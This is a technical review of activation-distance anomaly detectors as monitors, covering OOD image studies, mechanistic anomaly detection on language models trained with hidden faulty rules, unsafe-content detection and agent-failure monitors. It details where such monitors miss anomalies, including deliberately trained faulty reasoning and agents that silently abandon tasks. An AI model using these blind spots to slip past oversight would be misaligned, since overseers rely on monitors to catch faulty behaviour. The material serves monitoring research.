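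Without a definition, researchers have looked for substitutes to measure. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) varies the network's weights slightly, many times, records how much each change affects the output for a given input, and compares the pattern with those of trusted inputs. In tests on out-of-distribution images, one version was competitive with existing detectors but did not beat the best of them. Another version beat existing detectors on images far from the training data, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

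The simpler substitute is a reference-set monitor, but using one requires the further assumption that a change in the model's reasoning will move its activations outside their normal range at the monitored layers. ARC's argument does not guarantee this. The practical reason to try it is that more elaborate methods have not clearly done better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that techniques designed to follow a model's mechanisms did not consistently beat baselines that use only its activations.

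## The case that distance answers the wrong question

A distance score measures how far an input's activation lies from the reference activations, but the user of a monitor usually wants to know whether the input came from the same source as the examples on which the network was shown to work. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the two can disagree for reasons so basic that a better distance formula won't fix the problem. Their criticism covers detectors built on a classifier trained only on the known classes. They similarly criticize detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence, because a photograph containing two known objects can leave the classifier unsure of the label even though nothing in the photograph is unfamiliar.

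A foreign input can end up close to the reference set for two reasons. The network may never have learned anything that distinguishes the input from the known classes, or it may represent the difference in only a few directions among hundreds, where the distance formula gives it too little weight.

### Features the classifier never learned

A classifier is trained only to separate its known classes. A network that learns to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If a dog shares a feature that the network uses to identify trucks, the network may give it activations close to those of trucks.

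Li and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a small image network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Presumably the network had learned to recognise cats by features such as fur and ears, which are enough to tell them from aeroplanes and trucks but which dogs also have.

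Similarly, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) had already proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the more successful detectors, which use the classifier's raw class scores (logits), work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing rather than by detecting new ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class raised about ten features above an activation of 1, while an image from the other four classes raised about six. The unfamiliar images mostly lay in the middle of the activation space, between the known classes, rather than in a distant region of their own. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that these detectors would therefore miss a new object pictured next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. They thought this limitation was probably inherent in learning from data that lack the new classes.

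Training a classifier on labelled activations from both known and foreign inputs can help show whether a detector fails because of the activations or the score. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, called such a classifier an oracle because it has seen the anomalies that a real detector would have to find without examples. If the oracle succeeds, the activations contain the information but the score doesn't use it, whereas failure suggests that the problem is in the representation. Garrepalli tested several detection methods this way and concluded that both the representations and the scores needed improvement.

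Li and colleagues ran a similar test on four networks trained on ImageNet, using three sets of foreign images: surface textures, nature photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate foreign images from normal ones. They describe one minus the oracle's AUROC as an irreducible error for any detector that reads those activations.

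Calling the shortfall "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is linear and can only divide the space with a flat boundary. If the normal activations formed a ball and the foreign ones a shell around it, a linear oracle would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate the two perfectly. The shortfall is a useful estimate of how much the features overlap, but a more flexible oracle might show less overlap.

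### Directions that dilute the distance

A numerical example shows the second problem. Take Gaussian data in 512 dimensions again, with the 95% cut-off for squared distance at about 566. Suppose the anomalies match the normal data in 511 directions but are shifted by four standard deviations in the remaining one. The shift adds only 16 to their average squared distance, while the squared distance of normal points has a standard deviation of 32. The monitor therefore catches about 13% of the anomalies. A monitor that measured only the affected direction would catch about 98% at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

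Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in their four ImageNet networks. They pooled the activations of normal and foreign images and found the principal components, the directions along which the pooled data vary most. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between the distance and the oracle, so the activations contained most of the usable information, but the ordinary distance did not capture it.

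Nobody could repeat this in deployment, because choosing the components requires the foreign images. Components chosen for one kind of anomaly also don't suit the others. In one of the transformers, the 32 components selected with ImageNet-OOD made those images easier to detect but made textures and nature photographs considerably harder to detect. Tuning the distance on the available anomalies may therefore weaken the monitor against different ones that appear later.

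Some detectors are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, takes a point's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the overall mean. Li and colleagues found that on the transformers, this and another well-known refinement, ViM, were negligibly better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

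Dietterich and Guyer's experiments also suggest that better features don't help much if the score can't pick out the relevant ones. They trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on ten others, then repeated this with 80 additional classes in training. The extra classes raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 0.757 to 0.886, but raised that of the Mahalanobis distance only from 0.540 to 0.588. A logit weights each feature by its relevance to one class, whereas the Mahalanobis distance weights features by how much they vary, using the same weights for every class. However, Dietterich and Guyer used raw activations. Scaling them to unit length, as Müller and Hein later did, might have narrowed the difference.

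Defenders of distance can fairly reply that dilution matters less for inputs that are very unlike the reference set. In the 512-dimensional example, an anomaly shifted by four standard deviations in twenty directions adds 320 to the squared distance. That is ten times the normal variation, so a distance monitor would catch it. This fits the good benchmark results on far images. But the criticism still holds for anomalies that differ in only a few directions, and the reply assumes that inputs that look very different to a person will produce very different activations.

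That assumption failed in a study of skin photographs, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on clean images of skin lesions, then tested detectors on images that also contained ink marks or colour charts. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red resembles the lesions and would be expected to stand out less. The missed cases mattered because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

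Anthony and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the 40 detectors they tested. On the real skin images, detectors that use hidden layers lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the artefact's colour was unlike that of the lesions. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence lost only 1.5 points, though most of them already scored much lower on the colour charts. To check that the classifier's task was responsible, they darkened the hearts in chest X-rays and retrained on the altered images. Bright squares added to the image were easier to detect with networks trained on the original bright hearts, and dark squares were easier to detect with networks trained on the darkened ones.

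Anthony and colleagues explain this by the formula for the distance. Colour differences tend to lie along directions in which the reference activations already vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so even a large change of colour adds little to the score. When Anthony and colleagues removed the five directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour, the gap between similar and dissimilar ink shrank. They had identified these directions from images with colour charts, so knowledge of one anomaly helped with a related one. This qualifies Li and colleagues' finding that choices don't transfer, but someone still had to suspect that coloured artefacts would be a problem.

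The pattern also appears in text. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained language models to classify newsgroup posts with one group left out, then tested whether detectors could flag posts from the missing group. When that group was about Macintosh hardware, every detector fitted only to normal posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier scored 0.882 after training on labelled measurements of how the model's activations changed when parts of the model were switched off. Across 19 settings, such supervised classifiers scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no unsupervised detector matched them.

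The same study also illustrates why a near-chance result is evidence against a distance score only if the supposed anomaly was absent from the reference set. On a set of scanned documents, Balachandran's own detector had an AUROC of 0.326 at spotting memos, far worse than chance, and a plain Mahalanobis distance had 0.555. But the network had trained on memos and the reference set included them, so the detectors were right to score them as familiar. With memos removed from both the training data and the reference set, the AUROCs rose to 0.911 and 0.937.

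### The best layer depends on the anomaly

Most of these experiments use activations from the layer just before the output, which retains mainly what the classifier needs. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested whether another layer would work better in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays without medical devices, and computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. In one test, the anomalies were scans showing a pacemaker. In the other, they were scans of women, and the network had trained only on scans of men.

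The last hidden layer did poorly on both, with AUROCs of 0.571 for pacemakers and 0.556 for women's scans. In the same type of network, pacemakers were easiest to detect after the 51st operation (AUROC 0.751) and women's scans after the 44th (0.722). Anthony and Kamnitsas also added artificial grey squares and white rings to X-rays. The two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths, and layer weights fitted to one worsened detection of the other. This is a problem for Lee and colleagues' 2018 method, which fits a single set of layer weights.

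An obvious remedy is to monitor several layers at once. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the network into four stages, gave each its own detector, and treated an image as anomalous if any of the four detectors flagged it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images left unflagged. On pacemakers and women's scans together, the four detectors reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted combination of layers.

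This answers part of the criticism, because a difference that the last layer has discarded may still be visible in earlier layers. But the researchers chose the four thresholds by searching for values that worked best on those two anomalies, and they describe the result as an upper bound. A builder without example anomalies would have to set the thresholds from normal data, and false alarms add up across detectors. If four independent detectors each pass 95% of normal inputs, together they flag 18.5% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each would have to pass about 98.7%, which makes each less sensitive. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the actual loss of sensitivity would be smaller. Monitoring more layers also doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant directions, since each additional layer brings hundreds more.

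### Some networks suit the distance better than others

Results also vary widely between networks trained for the same task. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared image networks that differed in design, size and pretraining. Across the twelve networks in its main comparison, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance's FPR@95, an error rate at a fixed threshold, ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. Networks that classified far more accurately did not necessarily give better detection.

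The useful directions also varied between networks. When Janiak and colleagues computed the distance from only some of the directions, some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed almost all the directions. One transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions. Keeping only the highest-variance directions would therefore help in one network and do harm in another.

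Two properties of the normal activations tracked how well the distance worked. The first was local intrinsic dimensionality, averaged over the normal data rather than used to score individual inputs. The second was how steeply the within-class variance fell from one direction to the next. Janiak and colleagues ranked the directions by within-class variance, plotted the logarithm of the variance against the rank, and measured the slope of the best-fitting line. A steep slope means that a few directions account for most of the variation within classes. Detection tended to be better in networks where the product of the dimensionality and the size of the slope was lower.

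Both quantities need only normal data, so a builder could use them to choose or adjust a representation before seeing any anomalies. Janiak and colleagues did this by dividing each activation by its length raised to a power β. With β = 0 the activation is unchanged, and with β = 1 it has unit length, as in Mahalanobis++. They calculated the product for a range of β values and used it to select one for each network. The average error was 37.2% for raw activations, 36.0% for unit length and 35.3% with the selected β, so selecting β improved only slightly on unit length.

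The evidence better supports a correlation between the two properties and detection than a causal link. Across networks, a low product went with good detection, but within a single network the selection rule usually picks the value of β at which the product is highest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not determine the one within a network, and that the product is a lossy summary. They also advise against basing deployment decisions on these scores alone.

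Measuring the geometry can thus reduce the damage from a badly shaped representation, but it can't reveal feature overlap, because all the measurements come from normal data. In the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the cat cluster would have the same shape whether dogs fell inside it or far away from it.

### Why larger models don't remove the problem

Li and colleagues found that scale helps, but slowly. Learning from more varied data should give a network more features for telling a dog from a cat. The largest of the twelve networks they compared was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. Even with that network, the linear oracle fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical detectors scored below the oracle at every network size, and choosing components with knowledge of the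 anomalies closed much of that gap.

Scale therefore reduces feature overlap but doesn't solve the problem of selecting features. A larger network computes more features, yet we still can't tell from its normal data which ones will matter for an unseen anomaly. Li and colleagues did find that confidence-based detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. However, those networks had already been trained on the "unknown" classes. Feature overlap may well be the smaller of the two problems for a model trained on very broad data, since few inputs will be entirely new to it.

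Adding an "anything else" class during training has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Why a density model doesn't remove it either

If a classifier throws away the information that a monitor needs, one alternative is to model the inputs themselves. A generative model can learn the density p(x) of normal data, and a monitor can then flag inputs with low density. Li and colleagues object that this still leaves out half of what is needed. The best way to rank inputs by how likely they are to be foreign is the ratio

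p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal)

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator.

They give a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect density model flags points far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 0.855. A model that wrongly places the normal data at an extremely negative value ranks larger numbers as more suspicious, and its AUROC is about 0.921, the best any score can achieve here. This model fits the normal data badly but scores well because the anomalies happen to lie on the side it ranks as more suspicious. If the anomalies had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be only 0.079.

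Li and colleagues saw a similar conflict with real activations. They modelled an ImageNet network's activations with one Gaussian cloud per class, the density model that corresponds to the Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike, which turns the score into ordinary straight-line distance. The model fitted the normal data worse and worse, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step. Kamoi and Kobayashi, however, had found that low-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance emphasises, were valuable for detecting images of house numbers. The best weighting of directions evidently depends on the anomaly as well as the normal data.

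Models of whole images had similar trouble. Li and colleagues trained several sizes of one generative model on photographs of faces and tested whether each assigned low density to CIFAR-10 images. As the models fitted faces better, detection first improved and then got worse. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on nature photographs but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

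Another weakness of density is that it depends on how the data are described. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that re-expressing data without losing information shouldn't change which points are anomalous. Density violates this principle. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The point 0.9 then has nine times the density of the point 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record x² instead, the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both points have the same density, even though the square root recovers x exactly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can give the points any desired ranking by density. The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of description multiplies both by the same factor at each point.

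A trained network arguably provides sensible coordinates for measuring density, rather than arbitrary ones. Le Lan and Dinh accept that prior knowledge can make density useful, but they want the assumptions stated. With activations, the choice of layer is one such assumption, and the chest X-ray results show how much can depend on it.

Some researchers test for *typicality* instead of density. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the centre is the densest point, but almost every sample lies at about the same distance from it. A typicality test based on that distance would therefore flag the centre as strange. Li and colleagues point out that a test based on the average of the coordinates would find the centre typical, because that average is close to zero for nearly every sample. The result therefore depends on which property the user chooses to test.

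The same decision arises over how much detail to model. Li and colleagues imagine a set of normal photographs covering 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that distinguishes breeds will rate any dog as far more anomalous than any cat. Detecting an unfamiliar breed requires this finer model, but detecting animals other than cats and dogs requires a coarser one that ignores breed.

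## The case for distance as one weak signal among several

A distance score that gives the wrong weight to some directions may still carry useful information. A middle view is that such scores beat chance often enough to be worth using where mistakes do little harm, but aren't reliable enough to be used alone. Johnston and colleagues came to this view after testing simple versions of Christiano's proposal for detecting unusual reasoning. They concluded that the methods might work in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes ones would probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

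Suppose a developer screens 1,000 training examples with a monitor whose AUROC is 0.8, and 100 of the examples would teach the model something bad. If the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that discards 20% of the good examples (180) also discards about 64 of the bad ones. The share of bad examples falls from 10% to just under 5%. But if the monitor has to stop a single disastrous action, it will miss that action more than a third of the time at the same threshold, and about two-thirds of the time at a threshold that flags only 5% of normal actions.

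### Results on the quirky models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of a dozen tasks from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The faulty rules for Bob-like names are simple but consistent. In the addition task, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, so the model should accept 23 + 45 = 78 and reject 68. In another task, the model must say whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and the faulty rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains words such as "not".

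The reference set uses four Alice-like names, and the test uses twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor (LOF) did slightly better, with 0.846 and 0.762.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. The table gives the mean and best AUROC among all detectors that saw only the reference set in advance. An asterisk means the model never learned to answer the two kinds of prompt differently.

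| Task | Mean: Mistral | Mean: Llama | Best: Mistral | Best: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.524* | 0.952 | 0.583* |
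| Sentence implication (NLI) | 0.736 | 0.529* | 0.957 | 0.558* |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415* | 0.642 | 0.572* |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect for both models. On the other tasks, Llama's mean scores were all near or below chance. The "best" columns are optimistic because they show the detector that turned out to score highest, and a builder has to choose a detector before seeing the results.

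Three of Llama's five poor results come from tasks where the model had no second way of answering for a monitor to find, so they are not really misses. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their averages for Llama include them. Without those three tasks, Llama's average rises from 0.741 to 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.762 to 0.843 for LOF.

That makes Llama look about as easy to monitor as Mistral, but five of its seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. On the five tasks that both models learned and that have LOF results, LOF averaged 0.927 on Mistral and 0.798 on Llama. The difference comes mostly from Population and Sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty rule and LOF scored only 0.581 and 0.488. EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, called the Llama results discouraging in its second progress update and gave the work a lower priority.

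On modular addition, Mistral had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet some detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. They must have picked up some other difference, perhaps one between the two groups of names that had little effect on the answers. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a monitor has detected faulty reasoning.

Detection worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.790 where they disagree. This suits Christiano's proposal, but an operator who cares only about wrong answers would have to investigate many flags on correct answers.

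### How far apart the two groups lie

Johnston and colleagues found a good predictor of when the Mahalanobis distance would work. They divided the squared distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations by the total variance of the activations. Detection was never good when this ratio was below 0.01 and rarely poor when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, a ratio of 0.01 means that the change of name accounts for only 0.25% of the variance, so this looks like the dilution problem again.

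A builder can't calculate this ratio in advance because doing so requires examples of the bad behaviour. EleutherAI tested the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no such examples, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio.

A batch of unlabelled test data can partly make up for the missing examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods that evaluate whole batches detect anomalies better than those that take one input at a time. The best of them rescales the activations so that the reference data vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to the directions in which the test batch varies more than the reference data. This method averaged 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama.

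The method depends on many anomalies of the same kind. Suppose the bad inputs are shifted by four standard deviations in one direction. If they make up half the batch, the variance in that direction is five times that of the reference data, and the direction stands out. If they make up 1% of the batch, the variance is only 16% higher, which chance variation could easily hide. A batch method also can't stop the first bad action, since it has to collect the batch first. Johnston and colleagues compare it to improving a detector gradually as failures accumulate, which is reasonable only if no single failure is a disaster.

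### Why an earlier average was 0.95

These results look weak beside the average AUROC of 0.95 in the original work on quirky models, but that experiment used a different monitor. A linear probe at every layer learned to predict the model's answers to easy Alice questions, and the monitor computed a Mahalanobis distance on the list of probe outputs. The drop from 0.95 to 0.816 therefore can't be attributed to the new names alone.

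However, EleutherAI reported in its first update that the original monitor did significantly worse when rerun with the larger set of names. This was surprising, because a probe that predicts the answer should not respond much to the name.

The Mahalanobis formula suggests how a fixed name could make detection easier for a monitor that reads activations directly. If every reference prompt contains "Alice", the part of the activation that represents the name hardly varies across the reference set. The distance divides by that variance, so almost any other name would get a high score. The original test was easy because only the anomalous prompts contained a name missing from the reference set, "Bob". In the newer version, the normal test prompts also contain names missing from the reference set, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguishes the anomalous prompts.

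The newer version is the better guide to practice, but it is still artificial because a name in the prompt determines which rule applies and each model has only one faulty rule per task.

### When the right answers reversed

Two of the tasks contained an unintended shift. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set. In the population task, every correct answer was "true" among the easy Alice-like questions and "false" among the hard ones, probably because the easy questions ask whether a large city's population exceeds some figure. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how well the detectors would perform under this shift.

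On Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.524 for the science questions and 0.909 for populations, so a monitor can evidently still work when the answers are completely reversed. The population result also depended heavily on the model. The same questions gave a mean of 0.494 on Llama, even though it had learned the faulty rule too.

More detailed results suggest that the reversal accounts for some of the monitor's poor performance on the science questions. The model's activations probably reflect the answer it is about to give. If nearly all the reference examples are "true", a correct "false" on a hard question looks more unusual than a mistaken "true". The monitor should then rank Bob-like prompts as more normal wherever the two rules disagree.

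The scores in EleutherAI's first update fit this explanation. On questions where the rules disagree, a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the leading principal components had an AUROC of 0.195, and LOF had 0.296. On questions where the rules agree, the two methods scored 0.496 and 0.520. Johnston and colleagues also found that the science questions were an exception to their rule about separation, since the two groups of activations were far apart but detection was still poor.

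The reversal is a less obvious explanation for the near-chance results where the rules agree. Both rules give the same answer there, so the reversal can't favour Bob-like prompts, although it may add noise by moving every test activation away from the reference set. The two tasks differ in subject, in their faulty rules and in how strongly the model learned them, so comparing them can't show how much the reversal reduced performance. A test on the same science questions with balanced answers would be more informative.

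In the population task, the shift and the anomaly seem to have affected different directions in activation space. When EleutherAI plotted activations from the middle of the network, Alice-like and Bob-like prompts separated along the first principal component, and easy and hard prompts separated along the second. The Mahalanobis distance, combined across layers, had an AUROC of 1.000.

A monitor with that perfect AUROC could still be unusable as an alarm. The AUROC only measures how well the monitor separates hard Alice-like prompts from hard Bob-like ones, and both groups could be far from the easy reference examples. If they are, a threshold that passes 95% of easy prompts might flag nearly all the hard ones, including those the model answered correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* acknowledges that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

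### Whether several detectors are better than one

A weak signal can be useful if it fails on different cases from the other safeguards. The same paper argues that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than existing sources of information, as long as its errors are not correlated with theirs.

Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of Mistral. On Llama, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a score based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The score counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the reference set.

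These figures show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, but not that they miss the same inputs. Suppose two detectors each catch 60% of the anomalies on one task. Flagging every input that either detector flags would still catch 60% if they miss the same anomalies, but 84% if their misses are independent. The correlation between their AUROCs across tasks could be the same in both cases.

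A third kind of score was less closely related to the others. It is based on attributions, which estimate how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, were replaced by its average. The monitor looks for unusual patterns in these attributions. On Mistral, the AUROCs of an LOF score on attributions correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Attribution scores did worse overall, but they sometimes beat chance where activation scores did not, and the reverse was much less common.

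Simple ways of combining the two did not help. EleutherAI tried averaging their Mahalanobis scores, and merging the two sets of measurements before computing a single distance. The table shows results on Mistral for three tasks, and the average over the nine tasks with results for all four methods. These results come from the first update, which reports a higher average for the activation score than the later paper does.

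| Task | Activations | Attributions | Scores averaged | Measurements merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence implication | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.468 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.851 | 0.997 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.830 | 0.850 |

In most tasks, the averaged score performed much like attributions alone, and the merged version much like activations alone. One source seems to have dominated each combination, perhaps because the two were on different scales, so the failure of these combinations is only weak evidence that the sources contain the same information. Choosing the better source for each task would have given an average of 0.909, but a builder would need labelled anomalies to know which one to choose. Scores that don't measure activation distance, such as the one in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional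 Attribution*, may also be better signals to combine with it.

### Unsafe content in newer models

More recent work on unsafe content has similar results. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. The reference set for each model had about 206,000 safe examples, and the anomalies were harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

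The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.756 and 0.914, depending on the model. A linear probe trained on unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993. The gap was wider when each method's threshold was set to flag 5% of safe examples. The distance then caught between 26% and 64% of the unsafe ones, and the probe caught between 88% and 96%.

The probe had an advantage because its training examples included the kinds of harm in the test. Its lead might shrink on a new kind of harm. But no method that used no unsafe examples was best on every model, so a builder would still have trouble choosing one in advance.

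Chen and colleagues also proposed a distance score that groups the safe examples into clusters and uses only a small set of sparse-autoencoder features. When they added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources to the test, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. Adjusting the score within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised the AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model. So a few labelled examples can make a weak score much more useful, although the adjusted score no longer relies on the reference set alone.

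### Agents that fail without an error

The quirky models were deliberately trained to have faults, but agents can fail without such training. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that handle airline and retail requests for simulated customers. An agent might look up a booking, transfer the customer to a human and stop without making the required change. The run produces no error message, but the final state of the database shows that the task is incomplete.

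The monitor records the agent's last-layer activation just before each action. It computes the mean and standard deviation of every entry from successful runs only, then scores each step by its distance from the mean, with each entry scaled by its standard deviation. This amounts to a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries. A run's score is the highest score among its steps. The main test used 660 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, of which only 64 were successful.

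| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

The activation score did best, but counting the steps came fairly close. Some of the activation score's success might come from length, since a longer run gives the monitor more chances to find an unusual step. When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, the AUROC fell to 0.679. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in the retail tasks failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones and the activation score still reached 0.794.

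The activation score was weaker on the failures that are hardest to detect by other means. Among runs in which no tool reported an error, its AUROC was 0.624 (95% CI 0.523 to 0.720). In seven further tests on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure was a confident wrong answer, transcript length outperformed it twice and tied with it once.

Naagarajan and Streif also used the score to locate the step where a run went wrong. On the retail tasks it picked the labelled step 12% of the time, while a rule that always picks the last step was right 96% of the time. This gap reflects the labels more than the monitor, because when an agent gave up, the labelled step was the one where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Only 11% of the failures in the main test had an identifiable action that made success impossible.

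Unlike the quirky-model experiments, this study includes a count of the failures each detector missed. In a smaller set of 165 runs, Naagarajan and Streif set thresholds for the activation score and the wording score so that each flagged 10% of successful runs. Of the 144 failures, both detectors caught 62 and both missed 36. The activation score alone caught 18, including well-formed requests with invented order numbers, and the wording score alone caught 28, including very short runs that ended in a hand-off.

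The two detectors therefore catch different failures, but adding their scores together helped very little. Combining them with a third signal for tool errors caught about 91 failures at the same 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 90 for wording alone. Flagging a run when either detector flags it would catch 108, but would also flag more of the successful runs.

The monitor needs no extra runs of the model, and its AUROC hardly changed when failed runs made up 30% of the supposedly successful reference set. Naagarajan and Streif report that it beat a supervised probe by 0.842 to 0.793, but the probe was tested on runs it had not trained on, while the monitor's reference set included the successful test runs. When each successful run was left out of its own reference set, the monitor scored 0.781, about level with the probe. The probe had only 21 successful runs to learn from and might well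 outperform the monitor with more.

Most runs in these tests failed, which makes the monitor's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the combined detector catches 63% of failures. If 5% of runs fail, only a quarter of its flags are correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to rank runs for human review. Suppose ten of 1,000 runs fail. With a stricter threshold that flags 5% of successful runs, a reviewer would read about 55 flagged transcripts and find roughly six of the failures. A random sample of the same size would include any failures at most about half the time.

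## What ordinary changes in deployment do to the monitor

An operator who sends the highest-scoring runs to a reviewer, or blocks everything above a threshold, assumes that a score will mean the same thing next month as it does today. That assumption can fail even when nobody is trying to fool the monitor, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, customers start writing in another language, or a developer updates the model.

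Ordinary changes in deployment can make a monitor fail in three ways. It may flag acceptable inputs because they are new. It may pass bad inputs whose activations fall in a region that the reference set covers. Or the model may change, so that the stored activations come from a network that is no longer running. False alarms are easy to notice because someone has to deal with them, but bad inputs that pass often leave no visible sign.

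### How small changes add up

Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of their squares. On the reference data, this sum averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and a threshold of 1,075 flags 5% of inputs.

If every variance rises by 10%, each feature's typical size grows by just under 5%, which would be hard to notice in any single feature. But the average sum rises to 1,100, which is above the threshold, so the monitor flags about 69% of inputs.

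With n features, the rise adds 0.1n to the average sum. The sum's standard deviation is normally √(2n), so the average moves by about 0.07√n standard deviations, which is 0.07 for one feature and 2.2 for a thousand.

| Independent features | Threshold for 5% false alarms | False alarms after variances rise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 124.3 | 17.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,074.7 | 69% |

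Small changes in the averages add up in the same way. If the average of each of the thousand features shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate rises to about 62%. If the variances instead fall by 10%, the rate drops to roughly one in 50,000, but an anomaly then has to be larger to reach the threshold.

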